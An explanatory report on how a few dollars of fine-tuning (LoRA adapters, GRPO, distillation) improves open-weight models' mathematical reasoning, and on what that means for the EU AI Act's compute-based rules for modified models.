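# Cheap reasoning upgrades to open-weight AI models and the rules for modified models

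## What are cheap reasoning upgrades, and why do they trouble rules based on compute?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A cheap reasoning upgrade is a short round of extra training, costing as little as a few dollars, that makes such a model better at multi-step problems, especially in mathematics. Someone with no connection to the original developer can do it.

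The European Union's 2024 AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or body that develops a model able to do a wide range of tasks and puts it on the EU market. Someone who modifies another company's model may become the provider of a new one. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, judges that mainly by how much computation the modification used, and cheap reasoning upgrades use very little.

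### How training produces a model, and then a reasoning model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength. Those strengths are the model's weights, and for most purposes "weights" and "parameters" mean the same thing. The network takes in text and computes which token (a word or part of one) is likely to come next. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the output.

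Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually by far the largest. The network learns to predict text, often trillions of tokens of it, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts, some arithmetic and some programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

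Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been pretrained. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that it uses the same technical operations as pretraining. The two differ in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect. Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In fine-tuning by imitation, the developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. The examples may come from people or from a stronger model, and using a stronger model's answers is called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

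Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a problem, without an answer to copy. A scoring rule rewards or penalises each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because a short program can check a final answer or run code, so no human has to mark the attempts.

Both forms of fine-tuning require access to the weights. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access to the model over the internet controls who may fine-tune it, and how. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can continue training the model from where the company stopped, and the company cannot recall the copies. Upgrades can be so cheap mainly because the company has already paid for the pretraining, so the person doing the upgrade pays only for the last small step.

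A reasoning model is a language model fine-tuned to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. An ordinary system answered "sugar cube" and then forced each line of the riddle to fit. A reasoning system worked through the lines one at a time, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. Writing out the steps helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one, so the model can store partial results and do more computation on the problem. It also makes each answer slower and more expensive, and the chain can drift off topic or repeat itself without making progress.

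For most of the past decade, AI progress came from larger training runs. Since January 2025, according to the same experts, it has increasingly come from post-training (fine-tuning and related work after pretraining) and from extra computation at the time of use. This shift matters a good deal for a law based on training compute.

### How to count the computation

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. An NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre processor, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, and Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a week at that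 speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Nobody has to count operations one by one. For most large language models a simple estimate will do:

C ≈ 6PD

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the six by counting operations. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then runs backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward run, or four more operations. The total is six operations per parameter per token.

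The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a worked case. An unnamed model has 1.54 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.54 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

This model is small by today's standards, but a single A100 running at its full rated speed would need about 17 years to train it. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed (the Commission assumes half in its own examples), so more than 30 years is more realistic.

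The estimate is rough because it leaves out the operations that relate each token to the earlier ones, which grow with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore these operations because their texts, at 1,024 tokens, were short compared with the width of their networks, but leaving them out is harder to justify for the very long chains that reasoning models write. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the rated speed and the share of that speed achieved.

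### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers wanted to identify the most capable models, if possible before release. The Commission considered listing the abilities that matter and testing for them, but concluded that general-purpose models have too many uses for a precise list to be feasible. Lawmakers used training compute instead, and there was a decent scientific case for it.

That case rests on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. By their figures, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent if the developer splits the increase well between a larger model and more data. Reductions of this size matter because lower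 loss tends to go with better results on practical tasks, and because developers have multiplied their training compute by about four every year since 2010.

Heim and Koessler describe the administrative advantages of rules based on training compute. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, from the planned model size and amount of data, so precautions can start early. The calculation is easy. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. The measure also spares small firms and universities, because large training runs are expensive. They estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. Compute is also a hard measure to cheat. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test while leaving its abilities largely intact, but cutting the compute,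 with the same design and training method, yields a weaker model.

Several AI rules set thresholds based on training compute. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which puts it in the class with the heaviest duties. The Commission takes training compute of 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as the sign that a model is general-purpose. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI at the time of use, no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to the computation a model uses after training, although reasoning models do much of their computation then.

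Defenders of the thresholds never claimed they were very precise. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but because each correlation is rough, they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely. The EU already uses a similar filter for online platforms, which take on extra duties at 45 million monthly users, whatever service they provide.

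A first filter can be crude if its errors are random, but fine-tuning produces errors in one direction, because it can add more capability than its compute suggests. The scaling laws describe the effects of more pretraining, not of a given amount of fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent of pretraining compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it typically below that. Heim and Koessler recommended not counting it, partly because it is so small and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and measuring it each time would be a heavy burden. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can have as much effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Those are upper figures, and they cover other techniques besides fine-tuning. Still, if a stage that uses about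 1 per cent of pretraining compute can sometimes have the effect of several further pretraining runs, compute is a poor guide to the effects of that stage, even if it works well for pretraining.

### Nine dollars against a third of the original training

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) improved the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about nine dollars, including a dollar for testing the result. Under the Commission's indicative test, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 1.54-billion-parameter model in the worked example, which is about the same size, a third is 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost close to $39,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. That is more than four thousand times what the *Tina* upgrade cost, even though the model is tiny. The threshold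 is far higher for larger models.

The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and the Commission can now fine providers who break them.

The gap alone does not prove the rule wrong, because a test meant to catch major changes should let minor ones through. The Commission itself expected few modifications to reach the threshold at present. The gap is a problem only if a nine-dollar run can make the kind of change the test is meant to detect, which the Commission describes as "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". There is some reason to doubt that it can, because the model that Wang and colleagues started from had already learned from the outputs of a much stronger reasoning model. The nine dollars paid only for the final stage of training,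 and others had paid for the earlier stages.

Whether the modifier should have duties therefore depends largely on what the cheap run does to the model. If it mostly brings out a latent ability, the original developer could in principle have found that ability by testing, and it seems odd to treat the modifier as the maker of something new. If it adds an ability the model did not have, the original developer may have had no way to foresee it, and the case for putting duties on the modifier is stronger. The size of the gain also matters, as does its kind, since better scores in competition mathematics may not make a model more useful to someone planning harm.

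A lower compute threshold might catch the upgrades that matter, but it might also catch thousands of harmless ones. Regulators could instead measure how the model has changed, if they can find a test that is nearly as cheap and as hard to game as counting operations. Any rule must also make someone responsible for the modified model, which could be a company with a legal department or a student with a rented processor and an anonymous account.

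## How can a few dollars of training improve a model's reasoning?

Most cheap upgrades leave the downloaded model's weights unchanged. The modifier adds a small set of new weights, called an adapter, and trains only those. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

### What an adapter changes

A language model consists mostly of large tables of weights, known as matrices. At each layer the text so far takes the form of a list of numbers, x, and the layer multiplies that list by a matrix W to produce a new list, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning may change any entry of W. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction:

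h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The modifier chooses a small value for r, which is called the rank. A turns the k numbers in x into r numbers, and B turns those into d numbers. The correction can therefore change the layer's output in only r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs few directions. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and matrices 12,288 numbers wide.

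Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the modified model at first behaves exactly like the original. The correction grows as training proceeds.

A matrix of 1,536 by 1,536, a typical size in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 2,359,296 weights. At rank 32, A and B each have 32 × 1,536 = 49,152 entries, so the modifier trains 98,304 weights, about 4 per cent as many as in the original matrix. Four such adapters in each of 28 layers would come to about 11 million numbers, which fit in a file of about 22 megabytes, compared with about 3 gigabytes for the whole model. Anyone who already has the base model needs only the small file. They can keep the adapters separate and switch them on and off, or permanently add each BA to its W, which gives an ordinary model that runs as fast as the original.

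The computation shrinks far less than the file. Of the six operations per parameter per token in normal training, the four in the backward run do two jobs. Two of them carry the error from the output back through every layer, and the other two work out how each weight should change. Frozen weights do not need that last calculation. The error still has to travel through them, though, because there are adapters in the earlier layers too. With P parameters and D training tokens, this leaves

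C ≈ 2PD + 2PD = 4PD

The adapter's own operations add only about 6 per cent for the matrix above, so LoRA still saves roughly a third of the training compute. Hu and colleagues measured a smaller saving on GPT-3, where the time per token fell by a quarter.

LoRA helps most by reducing the memory that training needs. Training software stores several extra numbers for each weight it updates, and LoRA updates far fewer weights. On GPT-3, it cut memory use from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. On a small budget, this often determines whether the run fits on one or two cheap chips. However, the run is cheap mainly because the model is small (low P) and trains on little text (low D).

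### Copying a thousand worked solutions

One way to train on so little text is to choose it carefully. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 examples. Each example had a question, a reasoning trace (a written-out chain of steps) and an answer.

Most of the effort went into selecting the training examples. The researchers collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics, and used a Google reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, to write a reasoning trace for each. They removed questions with technical faults and then any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. They sampled from these across 50 subject areas and favoured long traces because they assumed that harder problems need more steps.

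Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which are fast data-centre chips. That is about seven GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or $14 to $21 if an H100 rents for two or three dollars an hour. The researchers updated all 32 billion weights, so imitation on this scale is cheap even without an adapter.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 problems for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is easy. Training raised the model's score from 26.7 per cent to 50.0 per cent, or from 8 problems to 15. On PhD-level science questions, the score rose from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent. A change to how the model is run then raised the AIME score to 56.7 per cent without further training. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces it with the word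 "Wait". The model then continues reasoning and sometimes corrects itself, but each answer becomes more expensive to produce.

According to the researchers' automatic marking, only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 training traces reach the right answer, so the model seems to have learned a way of working more than a stock of correct solutions. The choice of traces mattered a good deal. A model trained on 1,000 traces picked at random from the same pool scored 36.7 per cent on AIME. A model trained on the full pool scored 53.3 per cent, solving one more problem than the model trained on the chosen 1,000, but its training took 394 GPU-hours.

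### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher's traces, and most of the cheap runs that use it rely on a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which works like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several separate attempts, often four or eight. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many runs add a smaller reward for the right layout, for instance for putting the reasoning between two set markers.
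3. The program works out how each attempt did relative to its group. If attempt i earned the reward r_i, its advantage is A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. Training changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one.

If one of four attempts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO also caps how far a single step can shift the probability of any attempt, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average instead.

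If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO can therefore improve only base models that already solve some of the problems some of the time. It also uses more compute than imitation for the same amount of text, because the model has to write the attempts before it can train on them. Writing adds about two operations per parameter per token to the four for training.

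### The Tina run in detail

Wang and colleagues combined GRPO with LoRA in *Tina*, the nine-dollar upgrade. Their base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large reasoning model, R1.

The best result came from training rank-32 adapters on Open-RS, a public collection of 7,000 mathematical problems. Everything ran on two L40S chips, mid-range GPUs that each rented for about a dollar an hour. Each training step covered eight problems, with four attempts per problem of up to 3,584 tokens each. The best version came at step 450, about halfway through the problems. Training to that point took about four hours and cost $8. Testing that version on six benchmarks cost another dollar, bringing the total to $9.

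The AIME 2024 score rose from 23.33 to 43.33 per cent, or from 7 problems to 13. The average over all six benchmarks rose from 41.18 to 50.60.

These figures overstate the method's benefit. They come from a single attempt at each problem, and Wang and colleagues picked step 450 because it scored best on the same benchmarks they report. In the same run, the AIME score was 26.67 per cent at step 400 and 20.00 per cent at step 500. A real skill is unlikely to come and go within a hundred steps, so luck probably accounts for much of the peak. The researchers later repeated the AIME and similar tests ten times for the base model and for another Tina model, trained on a different set of problems. That model had also scored 43.33 per cent on AIME in a single run. Over ten runs it averaged 37.00 and the base model averaged 29.00, so a gain of 20 points became a gain of 8. Across the six benchmarks,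 the gain shrank from 7.2 points to 3.2. The researchers give no ten-run figures for the nine-dollar model.

Wang and colleagues also claim a 260-fold cost saving. They do not show the calculation, but it seems to compare the $14 cost of one full pass through the 7,000 problems with the $3,629 cost of DeepScaleR, which another team built from the same base model by training all its weights. The two runs used different data and different lengths of text. The Open-RS team's run is a fairer comparison because it trained all the weights on the same 7,000 problems. It cost $42, which makes the saving threefold.

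Longer training did not help. The Tina model with ten-run scores averaged 48.27 over seven benchmarks at step 1,000 but only 36.47 by step 2,500, well below the base model's 45.77. Stopping early saves money and avoids damaging the model, but the modifier has to know when to stop.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the adapter mostly teaches the model a format for laying out its reasoning, without changing its knowledge. They trained one variant with rewards for format and length but none for correct answers. It averaged 50.56 after 850 steps, compared with 49.45 for the ordinary version after 500. If format explains most of the gain, the training is bringing out an ability that the base model already had.

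### Which base models respond

Tina began with an unusually well-prepared model. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) tried a similar recipe on five small models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. Each run had at most 24 hours on one A40 chip, which cost about $7.20 and allowed fewer than 300 training steps. The runs used the Open-RS problems, GRPO with eight attempts per problem, and adapters of rank 8, 64 and 256.

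| Base model | Prior training | AIME 2024, before → after (%) | What happened on MATH500, an easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Long reinforcement learning for reasoning | 28.9 → 40.0 | Clear gains at rank 256 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | General instruction-following | 2.5 → 2.5 | Smaller gains at rank 256 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | General instruction-following | 1.0 → 1.0 | Some gains |
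| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Heavy mathematical training | 3.8 → 4.8 | Collapse at rank 256 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Heavy training for mathematics and reasoning | 9.4 → 8.5 | Collapse at rank 256 |

Only DeepScaleR made a clear gain on the hard test, and it had already been through the $3,629 of reinforcement learning. Even that gain is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues measured DeepScaleR without the extra training at 37.00 per cent over ten runs, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Differences in test settings may therefore explain much of the 11-point gain. Khan and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run.

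The broad pattern still fits the way GRPO works, because a model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no rewards to learn from. Khan and colleagues call this a cold start and suggest a short round of imitation beforehand, which DeepSeek had in effect supplied for Tina. They think the two collapses happened instead because a few hundred noisy updates disturbed models that earlier training had already tuned closely to the task. They did not search for gentler settings that might have prevented this.

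The two studies differ on whether rank matters. Khan and colleagues found that rank 8 consistently failed, whereas Wang and colleagues got similar results at every rank from 4 to 64. The scores are too noisy for either result to be conclusive.

Adapters can also fall short of full training. Tian, Li and Wang (2026) used several methods to train five models on 5,585 mathematical problems in *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*. On Qwen2.5-7B, training all the weights gave a MATH500 score of 75.0 per cent, while LoRA gave 65.7. On a model of the same size specialised for mathematics, the scores were 67.0 and 58.0. Tina's adapter matched or beat full training, but that result does not hold for every model and recipe.

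### One dollar, and thirteen numbers

Other researchers have made the update even cheaper and smaller. *Resa* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025), from the Tina team, cut training to about a dollar and 20 minutes by dropping reinforcement learning. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large set of simpler features, few of them active at any moment. The team trained the autoencoder on the activity of the Tina base model as it processed questions and answers without any reasoning steps. Then they inserted it into one layer of the model and trained LoRA adapters to minimize the resulting change in the model's predictions. Finally, they removed the autoencoder and kept the adapters.

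The resulting model averaged 48.06 over the six benchmarks, about the same as the 48.16 of a Tina model trained on the same data by reinforcement learning. Ordinary imitation of the same bare answers scored 39.00, below the base model's 41.18, so the autoencoder evidently made a difference. These scores also come from single runs, and the base model's was low. With AIME and one other contest averaged over ten runs, the base model scores 44.46, which would leave a gain of three or four points.

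Wang and colleagues also trained adapters on two other Qwen models with the same internal dimensions as the Tina base model, then attached them to the Tina base model with no further training. The average scores were 47.86 and 47.54, about the same as for adapters trained on that model directly. Tian and colleagues moved a different kind of add-on between models, and it immediately improved MATH500 scores in all three pairs they tried. An upgrade can thus work on models other than the one it was made for, provided that the internal dimensions match.

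The smallest update so far has 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) replaced LoRA's trained matrices with fixed ones and trained only a few values that control how strongly fixed patterns of change apply across the whole model. Training 13 of these values with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training the same 13 values by imitation raised it to only 83 per cent. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of information in the training signal. A model that imitates a trace has to reproduce every token, including incidental wording. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so the model has much less to store.

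Part of the gain on GSM8K may come from the training and testing set-up. Under a second set-up, the unmodified model already scored 88.2 per cent, and training 13 values raised that to 91.8. Gains were larger on harder tests. The average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, which is about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. Llama models improved much less than Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems. All their tests were in mathematics.

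The effect of a very small update also depends on which parameters are trained. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained only 10,000 entries of a LoRA adapter, which fit in under 40 kilobytes. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training randomly chosen entries barely changed the GSM8K score, from 9.5 to 9.8 per cent. Training the entries that a ten-second test had marked as most useful raised it to 64.2 per cent, slightly above the full adapter's 62.8.

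An adapter's size is almost no guide to the compute used to train it. In the GSM8K experiment, Morris and colleagues trained a 26-byte adapter by running a 7-billion-parameter model through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each. The model therefore wrote about 90,000 attempts, and the training error passed back through all its layers.

### What the headline prices leave out

The advertised price usually covers one successful run by people who already knew what to do. The researchers' own accounts allow a rough comparison with the cost of finding out:

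| Result | Headline figure | What it covers | All the training and testing described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tina (Wang and colleagues) | $9 | Training to the best version, and one test | $798 |
| Resa (Wang and colleagues) | $1 | One training run | $436 |
| Micro-budget runs (Khan and colleagues) | $7.20 | One run of 24 hours | About $108 for 15 runs |
| s1 (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 7 GPU-hours | One run on 1,000 examples | Over 400 GPU-hours |

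**Failed and discarded runs.** Wang and colleagues had to complete the run and test 17 versions of Tina to find that the one from step 450 was best, which raised the cost from $9 to $31. They copied their settings from two earlier open projects instead of searching for good ones, and the cost excludes those projects' own trials. The first version of the *Tina* paper reported a total cost of $526 for all experiments, and additional tests later raised it to $798. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random starts each, or 21 runs for every size of update.

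Gemini, the teacher model, wrote 59,029 reasoning traces, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept 1,000 of them for training. The seven GPU-hours exclude the computation used to write the traces and any share of what Google spent building Gemini. Tina used no teacher directly, but its base model had been trained on R1's outputs. A larger model in the same DeepSeek series was trained on 800,000 examples, according to Muennighoff and colleagues.

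s1 selected questions of the right difficulty by having two Qwen models attempt about 50,000 questions each and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark the answers. People had written the questions and the reference solutions. The Open-RS team drew on the s1 collection for the problems that Tina later used, so the later projects got this unpriced work for free.

Pretraining the base model takes by far the most compute. Training the Tina adapter took eight GPU-hours, while pretraining a model of about that size takes more than 30 years on one chip of a comparable class.

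Most of these costs do not recur. The Tina code, data and weights are public, so the next person can repeat the run for about nine dollars. Someone who wants a similar gain in a field without checkable problems, a published recipe or a well-prepared base model would have to pay for those first.

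## Is the added ability new, and how large is it?

A cheap training run could raise a model's scores by teaching it to do something it could not do before. It could instead make the model more reliable at things it could already do some of the time, which researchers call elicitation. If the gain comes from elicitation, the model already learned the facts and methods a problem needs during pretraining, and the extra training leads it to choose a good line of reasoning more often.

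### A few per cent of the tokens

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) argue for elicitation in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They studied four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it that another team had trained by reinforcement learning. The base models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, which was used in two pairs, one trained with GRPO and the other with PPO. Each base model answered the MATH500 problems, always writing its most likely token. At every position, they checked which token the trained model would have chosen after the same text.

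The trained model chose a different token from the base model at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions, and its choice was usually the base model's second- or third-ranked token. Akgül and colleagues write that it was always among the base model's top five, but their table shows exceptions at 0.01 to 0.12 per cent of positions. The differences occurred mostly where the base model was uncertain between several continuations.

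The researchers then had the base model generate text, replacing its token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This reproduced the trained model's score exactly, as it must if both models always pick their most likely token, since replacing every differing token yields the trained model's text. The control experiments are more informative. Swapping in random alternatives did no better than leaving the base model alone. Using the trained model's token only where the base model was uncertain recovered the whole gain for one pair of models and a good part of it for the others.

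Akgül and colleagues also trained a rank-32 adapter to copy the trained model's token probabilities on 100 randomly chosen problems. The adapter had less than half a per cent as many parameters as the base model, and it matched the trained model on MATH500 and GSM8K in all four pairs. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base model scored 23.3 per cent on MATH500, the trained model 49.2 and the adapter 49.5. The adapter had a finished model to copy, so the result shows that the change is simple, but not that finding it is cheap.

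To test that, they built ReasonMaxxer, a method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The base model writes 20 attempts at each of 150 problems, and the researchers keep 50 problems that it solves in some attempts but not others. They then train an adapter to favour the choices in correct attempts and avoid those in wrong ones, but only at positions where the base model's predictions were uncertain. On Qwen2.5-7B, a $5 run raised the average over six mathematics tests from 35.1 to 47.2 per cent. A full reinforcement learning run, which they estimate cost $6,300, reached 48.5 per cent.

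Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided the circular step. They chose the base model's tokens partly at random and substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' most likely tokens differed. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, reinforcement learning had raised the score of the pretrained-only version of Qwen3-4B from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Substituting about 4 per cent of the base model's tokens raised its score to 18.4 per cent, about nine-tenths of that gain. With no training, making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the gain.

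Other shortcuts failed. The trained model often writes "Wait", but forcing the base model to do so at fixed kinds of places cut the score to 4.5 per cent. A sampling method that favours the base model's likelier answers did not help on AIME either. The trained model has evidently learned when to stop and check, which a simple rule cannot imitate. This complicates the elicitation account, because even if the base model can already produce the right steps, choosing them may be most of the skill, as it is for a weak chess player who has the best move among five candidates.

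### Ten to a hundred parameters

Another argument for elicitation is that the update can be very small. A few numbers cannot store much mathematics, so if changing them greatly improves a model's mathematics, the model must already have contained most of what it needed. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues trained only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent.

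The "up to" figure is the best result from a search over many settings and random selections. Sehanobish and Lovering found that random selection works when a model learns by imitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning traces, and 5,000 randomly chosen adapter entries recovered half of the full adapter's gain on PhD-level science questions. With GRPO, random selection failed on their base models. They attribute the difference to the training signal. In imitation, successive steps push the weights in much the same direction, so almost any subset of weights accumulates a useful change. In GRPO, successive steps are nearly unrelated and mostly cancel out, so only a few well-placed weights do. The random-parameter result therefore supports elicitation by imitation more than elicitation by the kind of run that produced Tina.

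*Bits That Count* (2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one by measuring excess description length, the amount of information a model absorbs in training that also helps it on new examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines this quantity as the area between the model's error during training and the error it settles at on unseen data. The area stays small when the model already has the ability, because it quickly runs out of things to learn, while a model that has to learn the underlying concepts gains more from each further example at first. In the experiments, elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance, and sometimes a single example was enough.

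### Sampling the base model hundreds of times

A more direct way to find out whether a base model has an ability is to let it try many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it within k independent tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but at least one of 256 attempts will succeed 92 per cent of the time. Training that only makes existing solutions more likely should raise pass@1 a good deal and leave pass@256 roughly unchanged, while training that adds new solutions should raise both.

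According to Akgül and colleagues, Yue and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning win at small k and that their base models overtake them at large k. Zhang and colleagues found a similar convergence on their 120 problems:

| Attempts per problem (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning (%) | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
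| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning (%) | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |

The trained model leads the base model at up to 64 attempts, but the lead is gone by 256. Its answers are also less varied. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model produced only 3.2.

Other recent results agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before a short training run and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, though a drop of that size is one problem on a 30-problem test. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the model's internal activity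 and finds that training changed the probabilities of its outputs but not how it represented arithmetic errors.

Large values of k have their own weaknesses. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 256 blind guesses would hit the right one about 23 per cent of the time. Some of the base model's late successes may therefore be lucky guesses that followed bad reasoning. Failures are also hard to interpret because, as Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths*, no finite number of samples can distinguish a solution with zero probability from a very unlikely one. If all 256 attempts fail, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2 per cent.

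### When training does add something

Some researchers have found cases where the base model does not catch up. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses artificial problems built from grammar rules, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer. On the harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution tends not to fit within the limit, so the model has to find a shorter method. The pretrained model almost never solved these problems, even in 1,024 attempts, whereas the model trained by reinforcement learning reliably solved them within 16. Because the task is artificial, the researchers know what the model saw in pretraining, but the task is very different from the mathematics that cheap upgrades target.

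*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to add new ability in ordinary mathematics. The researchers gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem and picked out the problems it solved very rarely or never. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these. The researchers trained the original model on the solutions, then with GRPO, and repeated the whole cycle three times. Pass@256 over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. There were 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, and 226 of these became solvable after the training.

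The baseline scores in this study are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, scored 0 per cent on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7 per cent with 256. The plain pretrained Qwen3-8B scored 19.8 and 68.3 per cent on Zhang and colleagues' AIME problems. The test set-up probably lowered the models' scores, so some of the "new" ability may be ability they already had. Ordinary reinforcement learning had not extended the range of problems the models could solve, so any new ability probably came from the teacher's worked solutions.

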